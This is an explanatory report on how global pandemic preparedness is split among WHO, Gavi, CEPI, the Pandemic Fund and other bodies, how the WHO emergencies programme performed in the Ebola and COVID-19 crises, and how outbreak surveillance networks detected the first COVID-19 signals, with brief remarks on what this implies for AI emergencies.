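# Divided responsibility for pandemics: how the global health system performed in emergencies, and what it implies for AI

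## How the work of pandemic preparedness was divided

Pandemic preparedness is the work of preventing, detecting and containing outbreaks of infectious disease that could spread across the world. National governments do most of it, using their own laboratories, hospitals and border controls. Several international bodies, each with its own board and budget, support them. The oldest is the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, founded in 1948. Newer bodies include Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which buys vaccines for poorer countries; the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research; and the Pandemic Fund, which gives grants for laboratories, health workers and surveillance. Regional agencies such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) coordinate among neighbouring states.

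No body directs all the others. WHO's *Reforming the global health architecture* (2026) lists "fragmentation, duplication, misaligned priorities, competition" among the faults of global health institutions, though it also credits them with large falls in child and maternal deaths. Analysts disagree on whether the division itself weakened the response to COVID-19 and later outbreaks. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence, because a fast-moving emergency that an AI system caused or enabled could exceed what one company or country can contain. Governments would then face the same choice between one responsible institution and several.

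### Functions and handoffs

A global risk function is one distinct job in managing a danger that crosses borders, such as detecting it, raising the alarm or paying for the response. WHO lists six essential global health functions, including "surveillance and health security" and "product innovation and access". These broad headings cover jobs that different bodies do at different times and with different powers. A more detailed list for pandemics would include leading the response, surveillance, alerting, vaccine research, financing, joint purchasing and monitoring, some of which are easy to confuse.

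Surveillance is the collection and analysis of signs of disease, such as laboratory results or reports of unexplained deaths. Alerting is an authorized official's decision that those signs amount to an emergency. The International Health Regulations (IHR), which are binding, require states to report serious outbreaks to WHO and empower WHO's Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern, the system's formal alert. Because surveillance and alerting are separate, scientists may know of an outbreak well before anyone declares an emergency.

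Funding is divided in a similar way. Preparedness financing pays for laboratories, staff and surveillance before an outbreak, while surge financing is released quickly once an outbreak has begun. The Pandemic Fund mainly finances preparedness. Its founders argued that without a dedicated fund, immediate needs would crowd out investments whose return might come only years later. Under its *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022), countries answer a call for proposals, a technical panel assesses their bids and the board decides. This process is better suited to building a laboratory than to responding in the first week of an epidemic. Gavi's First Response Fund, set up in 2024, is meant for the early days of an outbreak.

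Buying vaccines is also a separate job from deciding who receives scarce doses. During COVID-19, Gavi managed the joint purchases and WHO drew up the principles for allocating the doses.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), an independent panel, monitors the readiness of governments and institutions. This work is separate from disease surveillance and would not detect a new virus. The GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) describes a framework of 90 indicators covering risk, preparedness and the impact of past emergencies.

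When different bodies hold different functions, there are handoffs, points at which one body must take up another's work. Under its *Articles of Association* (2025), for instance, CEPI invests in vaccines for which "there is market failure or no commercial market exists". A successful vaccine then needs a regulator's approval and usually WHO prequalification, a quality check that international buyers rely on. After that, it needs a buyer and a national health service to administer it.

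Mpox, a viral disease that became an international emergency in 2022 and again in 2024, shows why the handoffs between functions deserve as much attention as the functions themselves. Nishtar (2026), Gavi's chief executive, writes in *Our global health architecture needs urgent reform* that the First Response Fund let Gavi buy mpox vaccine at scale within days of prequalification. The GPMB, which counts from the start of the outbreak, finds that vaccines took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries. Both statements can be true because Nishtar's covers only the time from prequalification to purchase.

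### The main bodies and their origins

Most of these bodies took their present form after a particular crisis:

- **1948.** States establish WHO as part of the new United Nations system.
- **2000.** Governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation form Gavi to bring vaccines to children in the poorest countries. Its origin lies in routine immunization, and no single outbreak prompted it.
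- **2005.** WHO's members rewrite the IHR, which date from 1969, after the SARS epidemic of 2003.
- **2015 to 2018.** Ebola kills more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. The African Union's Assembly endorses Africa CDC in January 2015, while the epidemic is still under way. CEPI follows in 2017, and WHO and the World Bank set up the GPMB in 2018.
- **2022.** After COVID-19, the World Bank approves the Pandemic Fund at the request of the G20 group of large economies. The African Union turns Africa CDC from a technical arm into an autonomous agency, which according to Health Policy Watch reports directly to heads of state.

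| Body | Founded | Legal form | Who decides | Main source of money | Assigned function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 1948 | UN specialized agency | Assembly of member states; smaller Executive Board | Members' dues and, in larger part, voluntary contributions | Directing and coordinating; setting standards; custody of the IHR |
| IHR | 1969; present version 2005 | Binding regulations under WHO's constitution | States parties; WHO administers | No fund of their own | Rules for reporting outbreaks and raising the alarm |
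| CEPI | 2017 | Norwegian non-profit association | 12 voting members: 4 for investors, 8 independent | Governments and foundations | Vaccine research and development |
| Gavi | 2000 | Swiss foundation | 18 representatives, 9 independents, chief executive | Governments, foundations, companies, capital markets | Buying vaccines and supporting their delivery |
| GPMB | 2018; mandate ends 2026 | Independent panel under WHO and World Bank | Political leaders, agency heads and experts | Small secretariat at WHO; gives no grants | Monitoring of readiness |
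| Pandemic Fund | 2022 | Trust fund at the World Bank | 21 votes: 9 donor, 9 recipient, 1 foundation, 2 civil society | Governments and foundations | Preparedness financing |
| Africa CDC | 2015 decision; autonomous 2022 | Agency of the African Union | Council of heads of state; governing board | African Union budget and outside partners | Regional surveillance and coordination |

The legal forms determine who can block a decision. At CEPI, the Investors Council, made up of its funders, must approve any single commitment above $100 million before it reaches the board. The Pandemic Fund's board decides by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the funders present and, separately, two-thirds of the bloc that combines recipient countries and civil society, so either side can stop a grant. Comparable arrangements for the IHR are still being set up. In *WHO*, a briefing for the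 advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) describe draft terms of reference for a new committee of states to oversee the regulations and for a mechanism to coordinate their financing. They warn that the drafts could weaken the oversight that states are supposed to exercise.

WHO has no power to instruct CEPI, Gavi or the Pandemic Fund, though it can persuade them and often supplies the expertise they rely on. It attends CEPI's board without a vote and holds one of the 27 voting seats on Gavi's board. The Pandemic Fund's framework acknowledges WHO as "the directing and coordinating authority for health within the United Nations system". A senior WHO official chairs the Fund's technical panel, which advises on grants, and sits on the Fund's board without a vote.

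### Three meanings of "split"

Critics who call the system split or fragmented may mean different things. One complaint is about function, either because separate bodies do separate jobs or because two bodies claim the same job. Africa CDC's new statute created a clear case of two bodies claiming the same job. WHO's regional office for Africa objected to letting Africa CDC declare and coordinate health emergencies because WHO already did both, according to *African Union passed statute giving Africa CDC more independence*, an article from Devex, a news service on international development. The African Union approved the statute anyway.

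WHO's members are states, whereas vaccine manufacturers, civil society groups and the Gates Foundation also have seats at Gavi. Even where the same country belongs to several bodies, different parts of its government may represent it. Health ministries usually lead at WHO. The Pandemic Fund's *Governing Board* lists finance ministry officials as the representatives of Japan and Saudi Arabia, and a State Department official as the representative of the United States. Alter and Raustiala (2018) argue in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* that two institutions with identical member states will still decide differently if one has economists on its staff and regular contact with industry, and the other has an environmental mandate and close ties to civil society. Some governments make their representation more consistent by sending the same person to several bodies. Norway's alternate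 member at the Pandemic Fund also represents the country at CEPI and in negotiations on the planned system for sharing pathogens and the products that result from them.

The institutions are only partly divided by source of money, because much of it comes from the same governments. The United States and the European Commission each promised $450 million of the Pandemic Fund's first $1.4 billion, and both have also been large donors to Gavi. The World Bank acts as trustee for the Pandemic Fund and for other funds that support Gavi and CEPI. The terms of the funding differ, however. *The battle for global health supremacy* (Seitz, 2026) notes that earmarked voluntary contributions make up the bulk of WHO's budget, so donors largely choose what WHO works on. At Gavi, funding also affects who sits on the board. A spokesperson told Devex, in *Scoop*, that donors share out their board seats according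 to financial commitments, and that the United States had lost its seat because it had not yet pledged.

Organizations that share donors are also exposed to the same funding cuts. The announced American withdrawal from WHO left it with a budget gap of more than $1.05 billion, according to Sakamoto, Komada and Nakatani (2026). Separate boards give little protection when one large donor cuts funding everywhere, and merging the boards would not restore the money.

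### One institution or several

Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping international institutions on one subject with no single body above them. Alter and Raustiala consider the lack of hierarchy the essential feature, because no one has the agreed-upon authority to decide which body or rule prevails in a conflict. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor 2010) places such complexes in the middle of a continuum that runs from a single institution with comprehensive rules to scattered institutions with weak links or none. Global health is probably closer to the integrated end than climate policy is, since WHO and the IHR give it a recognizable core.

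One argument for a single institution is that states negotiate only once, know where to look for information and can monitor one another under one set of rules. Alter and Raustiala accept that an encompassing institution might be more efficient and effective. In a regime complex, some goals "fall through the cracks between institutional mandates and policies", which in a pandemic would mean that one institution hands over a task and no other takes it up. Accountability is also weaker, because governments can blame the institutions, the institutions can blame one another, and a government that dislikes a decision in one forum can turn to another. Wealthy states can do this most easily because they have the staff and lawyers, though scholars dispute how much powerful states gain overall. Drezner (2009), in *The power and peril of international regime complexity*, judged the effect on powerful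 states' strategies still open to debate.

Keohane and Victor give three reasons why several institutions tend to emerge rather than one. The functional reason is that a large problem is often many problems with different structures. Pandemics fit this description because choosing among risky vaccine projects requires scientific and commercial judgement, while declaring an emergency requires legal standing with governments. The strategic reason is that states with similar interests form clubs and see little gain in the concessions a universal agreement would demand. The organizational reason is that states resist changing an institution they have built to their liking. Alter and Raustiala add that founding a new body is often easier than reforming an old one. They cite the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which states created about half a century after WHO as an alternative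 that was more flexible and friendlier to the private sector.

Division can also bring benefits, because several institutions can experiment at once, attract new donors and make progress on one part of a problem while governments are deadlocked on another. But Keohane and Victor qualify their defence of regime complexes. They compare them with whatever comprehensive regime is politically feasible, a much lower bar than an ideal one, and they require a good complex to meet standards of coherence, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (roughly, rules that keep up with the science).

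Their example is also climate change, where flexibility means being able to revise rules over years. In an outbreak, one organization must be able to pass a task to another within days or weeks, and an arrangement might do the first well and the second badly. Nishtar argues that in emergencies, "Duplication and fragmentation among partners in the response can only ever mean delay." Nishtar proposes a focused mandate for each existing agency. This is an argument for dividing the work better, and Nishtar, as the head of Gavi, has an interest in it.

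Integration also has to start from existing institutions. Alter and Raustiala point out that a new body covering the whole field would almost inevitably overlap with its predecessors, and that states with the power to block it may prefer the old rules. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, set up a joint process to reform the global health architecture, with a task force of up to 25 members that includes representatives of Gavi, CEPI and the Pandemic Fund. The task force can only make recommendations, and the Assembly and each partner organization's board will decide separately whether to adopt them.

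## The WHO Health Emergencies Programme as lead agency

WHO is usually the lead agency in international outbreaks, meaning the body that others accept as directing or coordinating the response. Since 2016 it has filled this role through its Health Emergencies Programme. It convenes governments, UN agencies and charities to agree on priorities, directs its own emergency staff, and issues technical guidance on topics such as laboratory methods and school closures.

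WHO cannot compel a state to follow its guidance, even under the binding IHR. During the West African Ebola epidemic, more than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO recommended, according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts who reviewed WHO's performance. Some never gave a justification when WHO asked for one. Bezruki and Moon (2021) observe in *Always fighting the last war?* that WHO usually has only diplomacy, without "the teeth of hard law or financial incentives".

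Humanitarian agencies are also free to refuse, because WHO's authority over them rests on their consent. They gave it in June 2016, when the heads of the main humanitarian organizations agreed that their work in large outbreaks would come under WHO's "strategic and technical leadership", as WHO (2016) reported to its regional committees.

### The failure in West Africa

The West African Ebola epidemic began in 2013 and affected more than 27,500 people, by the UN's count. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August 2014. *Toward a Common Secure Future* (Gostin, Tomori and colleagues, 2016) puts the delay at four and a half months.

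The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel traced the delay partly to the affected countries, where surveillance was weak and some authorities at first denied the outbreak. Previous Ebola outbreaks had been small, so few people outside the region took the early warnings seriously. But WHO had its own failings. Experienced staff at headquarters and in the regional office for Africa warned that the crisis was serious, but senior leaders either did not receive their messages or did not grasp their importance. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, also raised the alarm and did not get an adequate response. WHO's leaders worried about confronting governments and damaging fragile economies, and they remembered the criticism of WHO for declaring an emergency over the H1N1 influenza pandemic.

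WHO also had few people to send. It had cut nearly two-thirds of its emergency response unit, according to Gostin and colleagues. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, its regional office for Africa had fewer than 10 people working on outbreaks and emergencies.

Without a functioning lead agency, coordination differed from country to country. In Sierra Leone the British military coordinated the response and did not at first answer to civilian leaders, whereas American troops in Liberia worked under civilian authority. Charities lacked guidance and an adequate way to coordinate with one another. Even in 2015, some of the people sent to help told the panel they were unsure whom they reported to.

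In September 2014 the UN created a temporary body, the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), its first mission for a health emergency. The panel credited UNMEER with attracting political and financial support but found it less successful at coordinating work in the affected countries. Barbara Stocking, the panel's chair, said that setting up a new system in the middle of a crisis is difficult and that humanitarian groups were used to the UN's existing arrangements, according to CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws*. The panel thought UNMEER might have been unnecessary if WHO and the UN had brought in the humanitarian agencies earlier. For future crises, it recommended a high-level UN envoy to raise money and political attention, and advised against another full mission.

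### A new agency, a UN-led body or a reformed WHO

The panel considered three options for the longer term. States could create a new agency for health emergencies, assign the emergency role to another UN agency, or invest in WHO until it could do the job.

It rejected a new agency partly because of the time and cost. Judging by the founding of Gavi, the Global Fund and two UN bodies, it expected setting one up to take one to two years. This would cost at least $100 million, and overheads would be at least another $100 million a year before any money reached an outbreak. A new agency would also depend on WHO for public health expertise, "creating an unnecessary interface". Another UN agency would have a similar problem, because it would have to coordinate closely with WHO over the IHR.

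WHO's own plan for its reformed programme allowed 24 to 36 months to recruit the additional staff, which weakens the argument about time. The argument about the interface is stronger, because separating the emergency response from the body that receives outbreak reports would have added a handoff at the point where the Ebola response had already lost months.

Gostin and colleagues compared the panel's report with those of three other commissions, including one convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and found that all four wanted a strengthened emergency centre inside WHO. The agreement eases the concern that the panel might have favoured keeping the work at WHO because WHO's Director-General had appointed it. Gostin and colleagues argue, however, that the UN should take operational control once an outbreak turns into a humanitarian disaster, because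 even a well-funded WHO could not mobilize enough political support.

### The 2016 design and what became of it

The World Health Assembly backed the new programme in May 2016. The programme brought WHO's work on outbreaks and humanitarian emergencies together under "one clear line of authority, one workforce, one budget", with common rules and performance measures. Its executive director would hold the rank of Deputy Director-General and be chosen through open competition.

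Authority depended on the severity of the emergency, which WHO grades from 1 to 3:

- **Grade 1:** the regional director manages the response.
- **Grade 2:** the Director-General assigns the response to either the regional director or the executive director, depending on the hazard and the capacity of the countries involved.
- **Grade 3 and declared international emergencies:** the executive director takes charge.

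For a major response, the executive director could move programme staff from anywhere in WHO within 72 hours. After notification of a high-threat pathogen, the programme had to begin an on-the-ground assessment within 72 hours and send the results to the Director-General within a day of finishing. These deadlines addressed the failure of 2014, when warnings stalled inside the organization.

An eight-member Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee would monitor the programme. The Ebola panel had recommended a stronger body, an independent board to oversee and guide the new centre. The committee can investigate and advise, but the Director-General still makes the final decisions on emergencies. According to WHO, the committee has reported to the Assembly through the Director-General since 2018.

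WHO put much of the operational design into practice. It was using the new incident management system for Zika and for yellow fever in Angola before the Assembly's vote. The oversight committee has reported regularly and visited WHO's operations in countries including Nigeria, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO also gained a Contingency Fund for Emergencies to pay for the first days of a response.

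The programme's funding was less secure. Its core budget for 2016–2017 was $494 million, $160 million more than before, but by late June 2016 WHO had only $183 million of it. The panel had urged states to raise their membership fees, which WHO can spend as it sees fit, but they did not agree to a significant increase after Ebola.

The single line of authority has also weakened. In its 2026 report, quoted in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the oversight committee warns that practice "has diverged from this model". It is particularly concerned that WHO has delegated a growing number of decisions on staff and budgets in emergencies to regional directors. The executive director now ranks a level lower, as an Assistant Director-General appointed directly by the Director-General, and has lost a permanent seat in the group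 of top managers. The committee calls this "a substantial erosion of the position's institutional authority".

WHO's constitution makes a single line of authority hard to maintain because regional offices answer to committees of their own member states as well as to the Director-General. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* traces this arrangement to a political compromise at WHO's founding. The arrangement gives countries more say over regional decisions, but it also creates within WHO some of the divided authority that critics see in the wider system.

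### The programme in COVID-19

COVID-19 was the programme's first pandemic. By early 2021 WHO had shipped protective equipment to 152 countries, sent biomedical equipment to 105 and published more than 800 standards and guidelines, according to Bezruki and Moon. This was a much larger operation than WHO managed in the first months of the Ebola epidemic, though the figures do not show whether supplies met the need.

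In May 2020 the oversight committee noted that delays in some official advice had contributed to uncertainty, and it recommended twice that year that WHO work more with outside experts. The delays were a weakness in WHO's traditional technical role, whereas the post-Ebola reforms had concentrated on field operations.

The programme also had staffing problems. In May 2022 the committee reported 859 vacant positions and many staff on temporary contracts, according to *Report of the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee*, a summary by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists. The committee also found that accountability among headquarters, regional offices and country offices was unclear, six years after the programme had promised a single chain of command.

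WHO's dependence on voluntary contributions added to the difficulty. These contributions, most of them earmarked, made up more than 80 percent of its funding by then. Money arrived slowly at first, and in March 2020 WHO appealed directly to private donors for the first time in its history. By March 2021 it had received $1.92 billion for the pandemic. The timing of the money and the conditions on it probably constrained WHO's response to COVID-19 as much as the total amount did.

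WHO had no more authority over states than in 2014. After declaring an emergency in January 2020, it recommended no travel restrictions on China, but 142 countries and territories had imposed restrictions by the end of March. One analysis that Bezruki and Moon cite found that WHO then largely stopped giving travel advice and deferred to national governments. More field staff would not have changed this. The 2016 programme was designed mainly to help poorer countries overwhelmed by an outbreak, and it gave WHO no new influence over wealthy countries that ignored its advice.

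### The withdrawals and the budget crisis

The United States had already threatened to leave WHO in 2020, but a new administration reversed the decision. It was WHO's largest funder, providing $893 million in 2018–2019, or 15 percent of its total funding. Other countries pledged about $471 million to fill the gap, a little more than half the US contribution.

In January 2025 the United States again announced its withdrawal from WHO. The United States and Argentina had both formally left by May 2026, according to Diplomatic Courier. Most of the financial damage came from the American departure. WHO cut its proposed base budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and member states approved a 20 percent rise in membership fees, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025).

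Even the smaller budget was not fully funded. Estimates of the remaining gap in May 2026 ranged from nearly $1 billion (Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*) to nearly $1.9 billion (Diplomatic Courier). Only 8 percent of the voluntary money supporting WHO's programme budget in 2025 was flexible or tied only to a broad theme, so managers had little room to move funds into emergencies. Planned fee increases are meant to cover half of WHO's core budget by 2030, but other donors may not make up the difference before then. Germany had budgeted only a third of the $262 million it pledged in 2024, according to the Health Policy Watch commentary *Germany Hosts The World Health Summit, But Has No Plan* (2026).

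The emergencies programme has a larger planned budget than it did at its founding, but WHO still has to raise most of the money. *Grim Warning of Dwindling Funds for Emergencies as States Vote on Attacks* (Cullinan, 2026) puts the programme's base budget for 2026–2027 at $918.5 million, with about half for country offices. In 2024–2025, the programme had a funding gap of $553 million.

Staff numbers are a better measure of what WHO can do. According to the oversight committee's 2026 report, WHO has lost 23 percent of its emergency workforce, and its Eastern Mediterranean office, whose region includes Gaza, Sudan and Yemen, has lost half. Health Policy Watch's *Operational Risks Amidst WHO Cuts* reports that across WHO, 2,507 people had left by 13 March 2026, including 1,232 whose posts WHO abolished. In 2025 WHO responded to 50 emergencies in 82 countries but raised only 58 percent of what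 it sought in its emergency appeal.

The oversight committee sees a precedent in WHO's cuts to its emergency teams after the 2008 recession, which were followed by the Ebola failure. The sequence suggests that damage from cuts may stay hidden until a large outbreak. It does not prove that the cuts caused the failure, since WHO's leaders also ignored warnings from their remaining staff. In late May 2026, soon after WHO had declared another Ebola emergency, British representatives told its Executive Board that they feared the programme did not have enough resources.

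### How operational should WHO be?

Supporters of an operational WHO point to places where no one else can lead. The Ebola panel thought WHO should mainly coordinate, with other agencies handling logistics such as transport, but it expected WHO's own staff to work on the front line at times, especially in fragile states. MSF runs field hospitals, so it sees the effects of poor coordination directly. Its *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that an earlier weakening of WHO's ability to coordinate contributed to critical delays in West Africa. An agency with people in the field can also learn sooner when its advice is failing.

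The case for a narrower WHO starts with the growing number of emergencies and the shrinking staff. In 2023 WHO's emergencies department responded to 72 emergencies, including earthquakes and wars as well as outbreaks. Malay Mail (2024) reported that the oversight committee urged it to get better at transferring responsibilities to national authorities and to define its role in long humanitarian crises. Some countries can now take over. In February 2026 WHO said that national institutions, with its support, had contained recent Ebola and Marburg outbreaks in a fraction of the time earlier ones took.

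Running emergency operations can also compromise WHO's independence. Some charities told the Ebola panel that WHO was too close to governments in the affected countries, and that this delayed information to the public and other responders. An agency that needs a government's permission to keep its teams in a country may hesitate to contradict that government. A purely technical WHO would face less of this pressure, though it would still depend on states for data and money.

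"Narrower" can also mean covering fewer subjects. The Harvard and London School panel wanted WHO's functions to be "far more circumscribed", but it supported an emergency centre inside WHO. On that view, WHO could keep its field teams and give up other work. Gostin and colleagues opposed paying for emergencies by cutting programmes on noncommunicable diseases, injuries and mental health.

In acute emergencies, WHO now steps back from operations "where countries and partners are able to lead" and steps in where no alternative capacity exists. This policy fits the evidence from both Ebola and COVID-19 reasonably well, but it requires WHO to know which partners are able to lead at a time when they are also losing money. The UN system relies on health cluster coordinators, who organize the agencies and charities working on health in a humanitarian crisis. In December 2024, 86 percent of the 28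 crises with an active health cluster had a dedicated, trained coordinator. A year later, 75 percent of 24 did, and half of the coordinators' posts were at risk for 2026.

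## Surveillance beyond government reports

WHO can't lead a response until it learns that an outbreak has begun. The first signal may be a laboratory result, a news story or a doctor's message to colleagues. Many signals are false alarms, and a true one may be too vague to act on until someone checks it.

Governments usually hold the best information, but relying on them alone is risky. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect an outbreak from its willingness to tell other countries. A government with few laboratories may be unable to identify an outbreak, and one that does identify it may stay silent because reporting can reduce trade and travel. WHO's advice against travel restrictions offers little protection, since many governments ignored it during Ebola and COVID-19. According to *COVID-19 and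 China*, a chronology by the US Congressional Research Service, China waited more than two months to report the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003.

The 2005 version of the IHR lets WHO look into outbreaks that governments have not reported. Under Article 9, WHO can take reports from unofficial sources into account and then ask the state concerned to verify them, but this is useful only if someone is collecting such reports.

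### How the four main systems work

The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) is a network of laboratories at 165 institutions in 135 countries, according to the US Food and Drug Administration. National laboratories test roughly 10 to 12 million patient samples a year (WHO, 2026) and send selected viruses to WHO Collaborating Centres, which study how the viruses are changing. Experts from these centres and from specialist regulatory laboratories meet twice a year to recommend which viruses the next vaccines should target, in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one (WHO, *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines*, 2026). This leaves about six to eight months to make, approve and distribute the vaccines. National authorities still decide which vaccines to approve.

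In February 2026 the experts advising WHO changed the recommended flu vaccine because a variant of the H3N2 virus, subclade K, had spread rapidly, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Updates Flu Vaccine in Response to Rapid Spread of New Variant*. They also review animal influenza viruses that have infected people and recommend candidate vaccine viruses in case one of them starts a pandemic. Regular vaccine advice gives countries a practical reason to keep sharing viruses. Most other pathogens have no equivalent arrangement, which the planned Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system is meant to provide.

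The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) mainly supplies people. WHO coordinates it, and partner institutions such as universities, laboratories and public health agencies lend specialists to countries that need help. It began in April 2000, when representatives of 67 institutions met in Geneva after concluding that none of them could handle every part of an outbreak alone. Its first major test was an Ebola outbreak in Gulu, Uganda, that October. By 2025 it had sent more than 3,600 experts to emergencies in 114 countries, according to UTMB's *GOARN Marks 25 Years of Advancing Global Health Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2025). These experts can investigate a possible outbreak on site, but only if the government lets them in.

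The Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases (ProMED) is an outbreak reporting service run by a charity, the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID). Anyone can send it a report, anonymously if they wish, and its team members in more than 24 countries search for more. A moderator who knows the subject checks the material, comments on what is missing or doubtful, and publishes it online and by e-mail. If the facts are unclear, the moderator labels the post a request for information so that readers closer to the outbreak can reply.

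Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which WHO developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, works on a larger scale. Its software gathers material from news sites, social media and other public sources, including ProMED, and sorts it for analysts at WHO and in national health ministries. The analysts decide which items to examine further and share their assessments. By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organizations and networks were using the system, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. In the same publication, an official at the World Organisation for Animal Health credits EIOS with prompting roughly 10 to 15 percent of official reports of exceptional animal health events.

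WHO opened its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin in September 2021 with German funding, and has run EIOS from there since January 2022. The Hub also develops analytical tools and trains researchers from poorer countries.

### From Wuhan to Geneva, 30 and 31 December 2019

The first signals of COVID-19 show how the informal systems work together. Most of the times below come from the Congressional Research Service. The times for Taiwan come from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019), and the times for HealthMap and the start of ProMED's inquiry come from AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?*. HealthMap is an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans online news and social media.

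| Wuhan time | Geneva time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Dec, 15:10 | 30 Dec, 08:10 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals an "urgent notice" about unexplained pneumonia linked to a seafood market. Someone leaks it within 12 minutes. |
| About 16:00 | About 09:00 | Ai Fen, an emergency doctor, reads a laboratory report that wrongly identifies SARS and shares a picture of it with colleagues. |
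| 17:43 | 10:43 | Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, sends the picture to former classmates. |
| 18:50 | 11:50 | The commission issues a second notice, which leaks within 10 minutes. |
| 31 Dec, dawn | 30 Dec, late evening | Taiwan's disease control agency sees online reports of at least seven cases. |
| 08:00 | 31 Dec, 01:00 | The agency contacts its counterpart in mainland China. It also e-mails WHO that day. |
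| About 08:10 | About 01:10 | Marjorie Pollack, ProMED's deputy editor in New York, is already following up a tip. |
| 10:16 | 03:16 | Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, confirms the notices through the commission's hotline and publishes a story. |
| 12:12 | 05:12 | HealthMap sends an automated alert. |
| 12:59 | 05:59 | ProMED publishes a translation of the Yicai report. |
| 13:38 | 06:38 | The commission issues its first public statement, reporting 27 cases, seven of them serious. |

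The information reached ProMED's readers just under 22 hours after the first notice, by way of a leak, a newspaper's phone call, a machine translation and a moderator.

WHO has given two accounts of how it learned of the outbreak. In April 2020 Michael Ryan, then head of its emergencies programme, said that headquarters had learned of it from ProMED and had told the China office to ask the government for verification. In a later timeline, WHO (2020) reported that the China office had found the Wuhan commission's statement online and sent a translation to the regional office, and that EIOS had picked up the ProMED report. Both accounts may be accurate, since headquarters and a country office can learn of the same event separately. Neither account gives a time. Several health authorities also contacted WHO that day asking for more information. In both accounts, WHO learned of the outbreak without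 a notification from China's government. It formally requested verification on 1 January.

### The benefits of overlap

Because several systems were monitoring for outbreaks, the mistakes of one mattered less. HealthMap was the first to publish outside China, but it rated the alert only three out of five for seriousness, and its researchers took days to recognize the alert's importance. Pollack published later but saw the significance sooner. The online discussion reminded Pollack of SARS, according to a report carried by the Pulitzer Center. Software at BlueDot, a company in Toronto, produced another alert on 31 December.

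The informal systems were only slightly ahead of the official statement, HealthMap's alert by 86 minutes and ProMED's post by 39. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) compared three systems and found ProMED the fastest, one day ahead of the official notification. Much of that day is probably due to time zones, because it was still 30 December in Boston when ProMED published. The post already included the figure of 27 cases, which a Chinese news site attributed to an official report. Wuhan's numbers had apparently reached the press before the commission put them on its website.

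A more lasting benefit was that WHO had grounds to question China without waiting for a notification. John Brownstein, who runs HealthMap, told AP that such tools force people "to be more open". It is unclear whether the leaks and press inquiries led the Wuhan commission to issue its statement sooner, but by the time it did, it could no longer keep the outbreak private.

The detections were also less independent than they appear, because nearly all of them can be traced to the leaked notices and the news stories that followed. EIOS picked up the ProMED report, and HealthMap helps run ProMED's website. Overlapping systems help if one analyst misses a story, but they help much less if the information never becomes public. If the notices had stayed inside Wuhan's hospitals, all the systems might have missed the outbreak for longer.

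### What the networks could not see

By then, private companies already held some of the most important evidence. On 27 December a genomics company in Guangzhou told Wuhan Central Hospital that a patient had a new coronavirus. By 29 December another company, BGI Genomics, had sequenced the virus. A source at BGI later told the Chinese news organization Caixin that the company had not understood the significance of its work because it did not know the virus was making several people ill. No one outside China could use public sources to connect the virus the companies had found with the cluster of cases the hospitals knew about.

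*Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* estimates that there had been about 3,400 infections in Wuhan, including undiagnosed ones, when the outbreak was identified. In its model, systematic monitoring in hospitals would have found the outbreak about three days and 1,100 infections earlier. Wastewater monitoring would have found it later than doctors did. These results are simulated, but they suggest that better clinical surveillance would have helped more than faster scanning of the news, since only about an hour separated the online alerts from Wuhan's statement.

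Above all, the networks could not establish whether the disease was spreading between people. That requires knowing when patients fell ill, whom they had met and whether health workers were becoming infected, and hospitals and local officials held those records. In *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), ProMED's moderator asked for this kind of information, including details of the patients, any "known common contacts" and laboratory test results.

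At least one doctor in Wuhan already had strong evidence of spread between people. On 27 December Zhang Jixian reported to hospital managers and the district disease control centre that three members of one family had the same unexplained pneumonia. Zhang later recalled thinking that only an infectious disease could explain it. Taiwan's e-mail to WHO mentioned that patients were in isolation, which its officials later said should have alerted specialists to possible spread between people, though isolation can also be a precaution. Mainland officials replied to Taiwan on the evening of 31 December that no obvious human-to-human infection had been found. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm human-to-human spread until 20 January.

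Better software would solve only part of this problem. The systems of 2019 relied heavily on keywords, and current AI models are much better at reading and translating scattered reports. The AI functions that WHO added to EIOS in October 2025 should help analysts find a cluster sooner, but they cannot analyze hospital records that the authorities have not released. Outsiders would still need the government's cooperation or evidence from cases abroad.

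### Funding and staff in 2025 and 2026

GISRS and GOARN depend largely on institutions that employ their own staff, so their capacity is not tied directly to WHO's budget. But governments must allow those institutions to take part. The American withdrawal from WHO therefore threatened both networks, though the United States has not left either entirely. The FDA's 2026 account of GISRS still lists the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention among the participating institutions.

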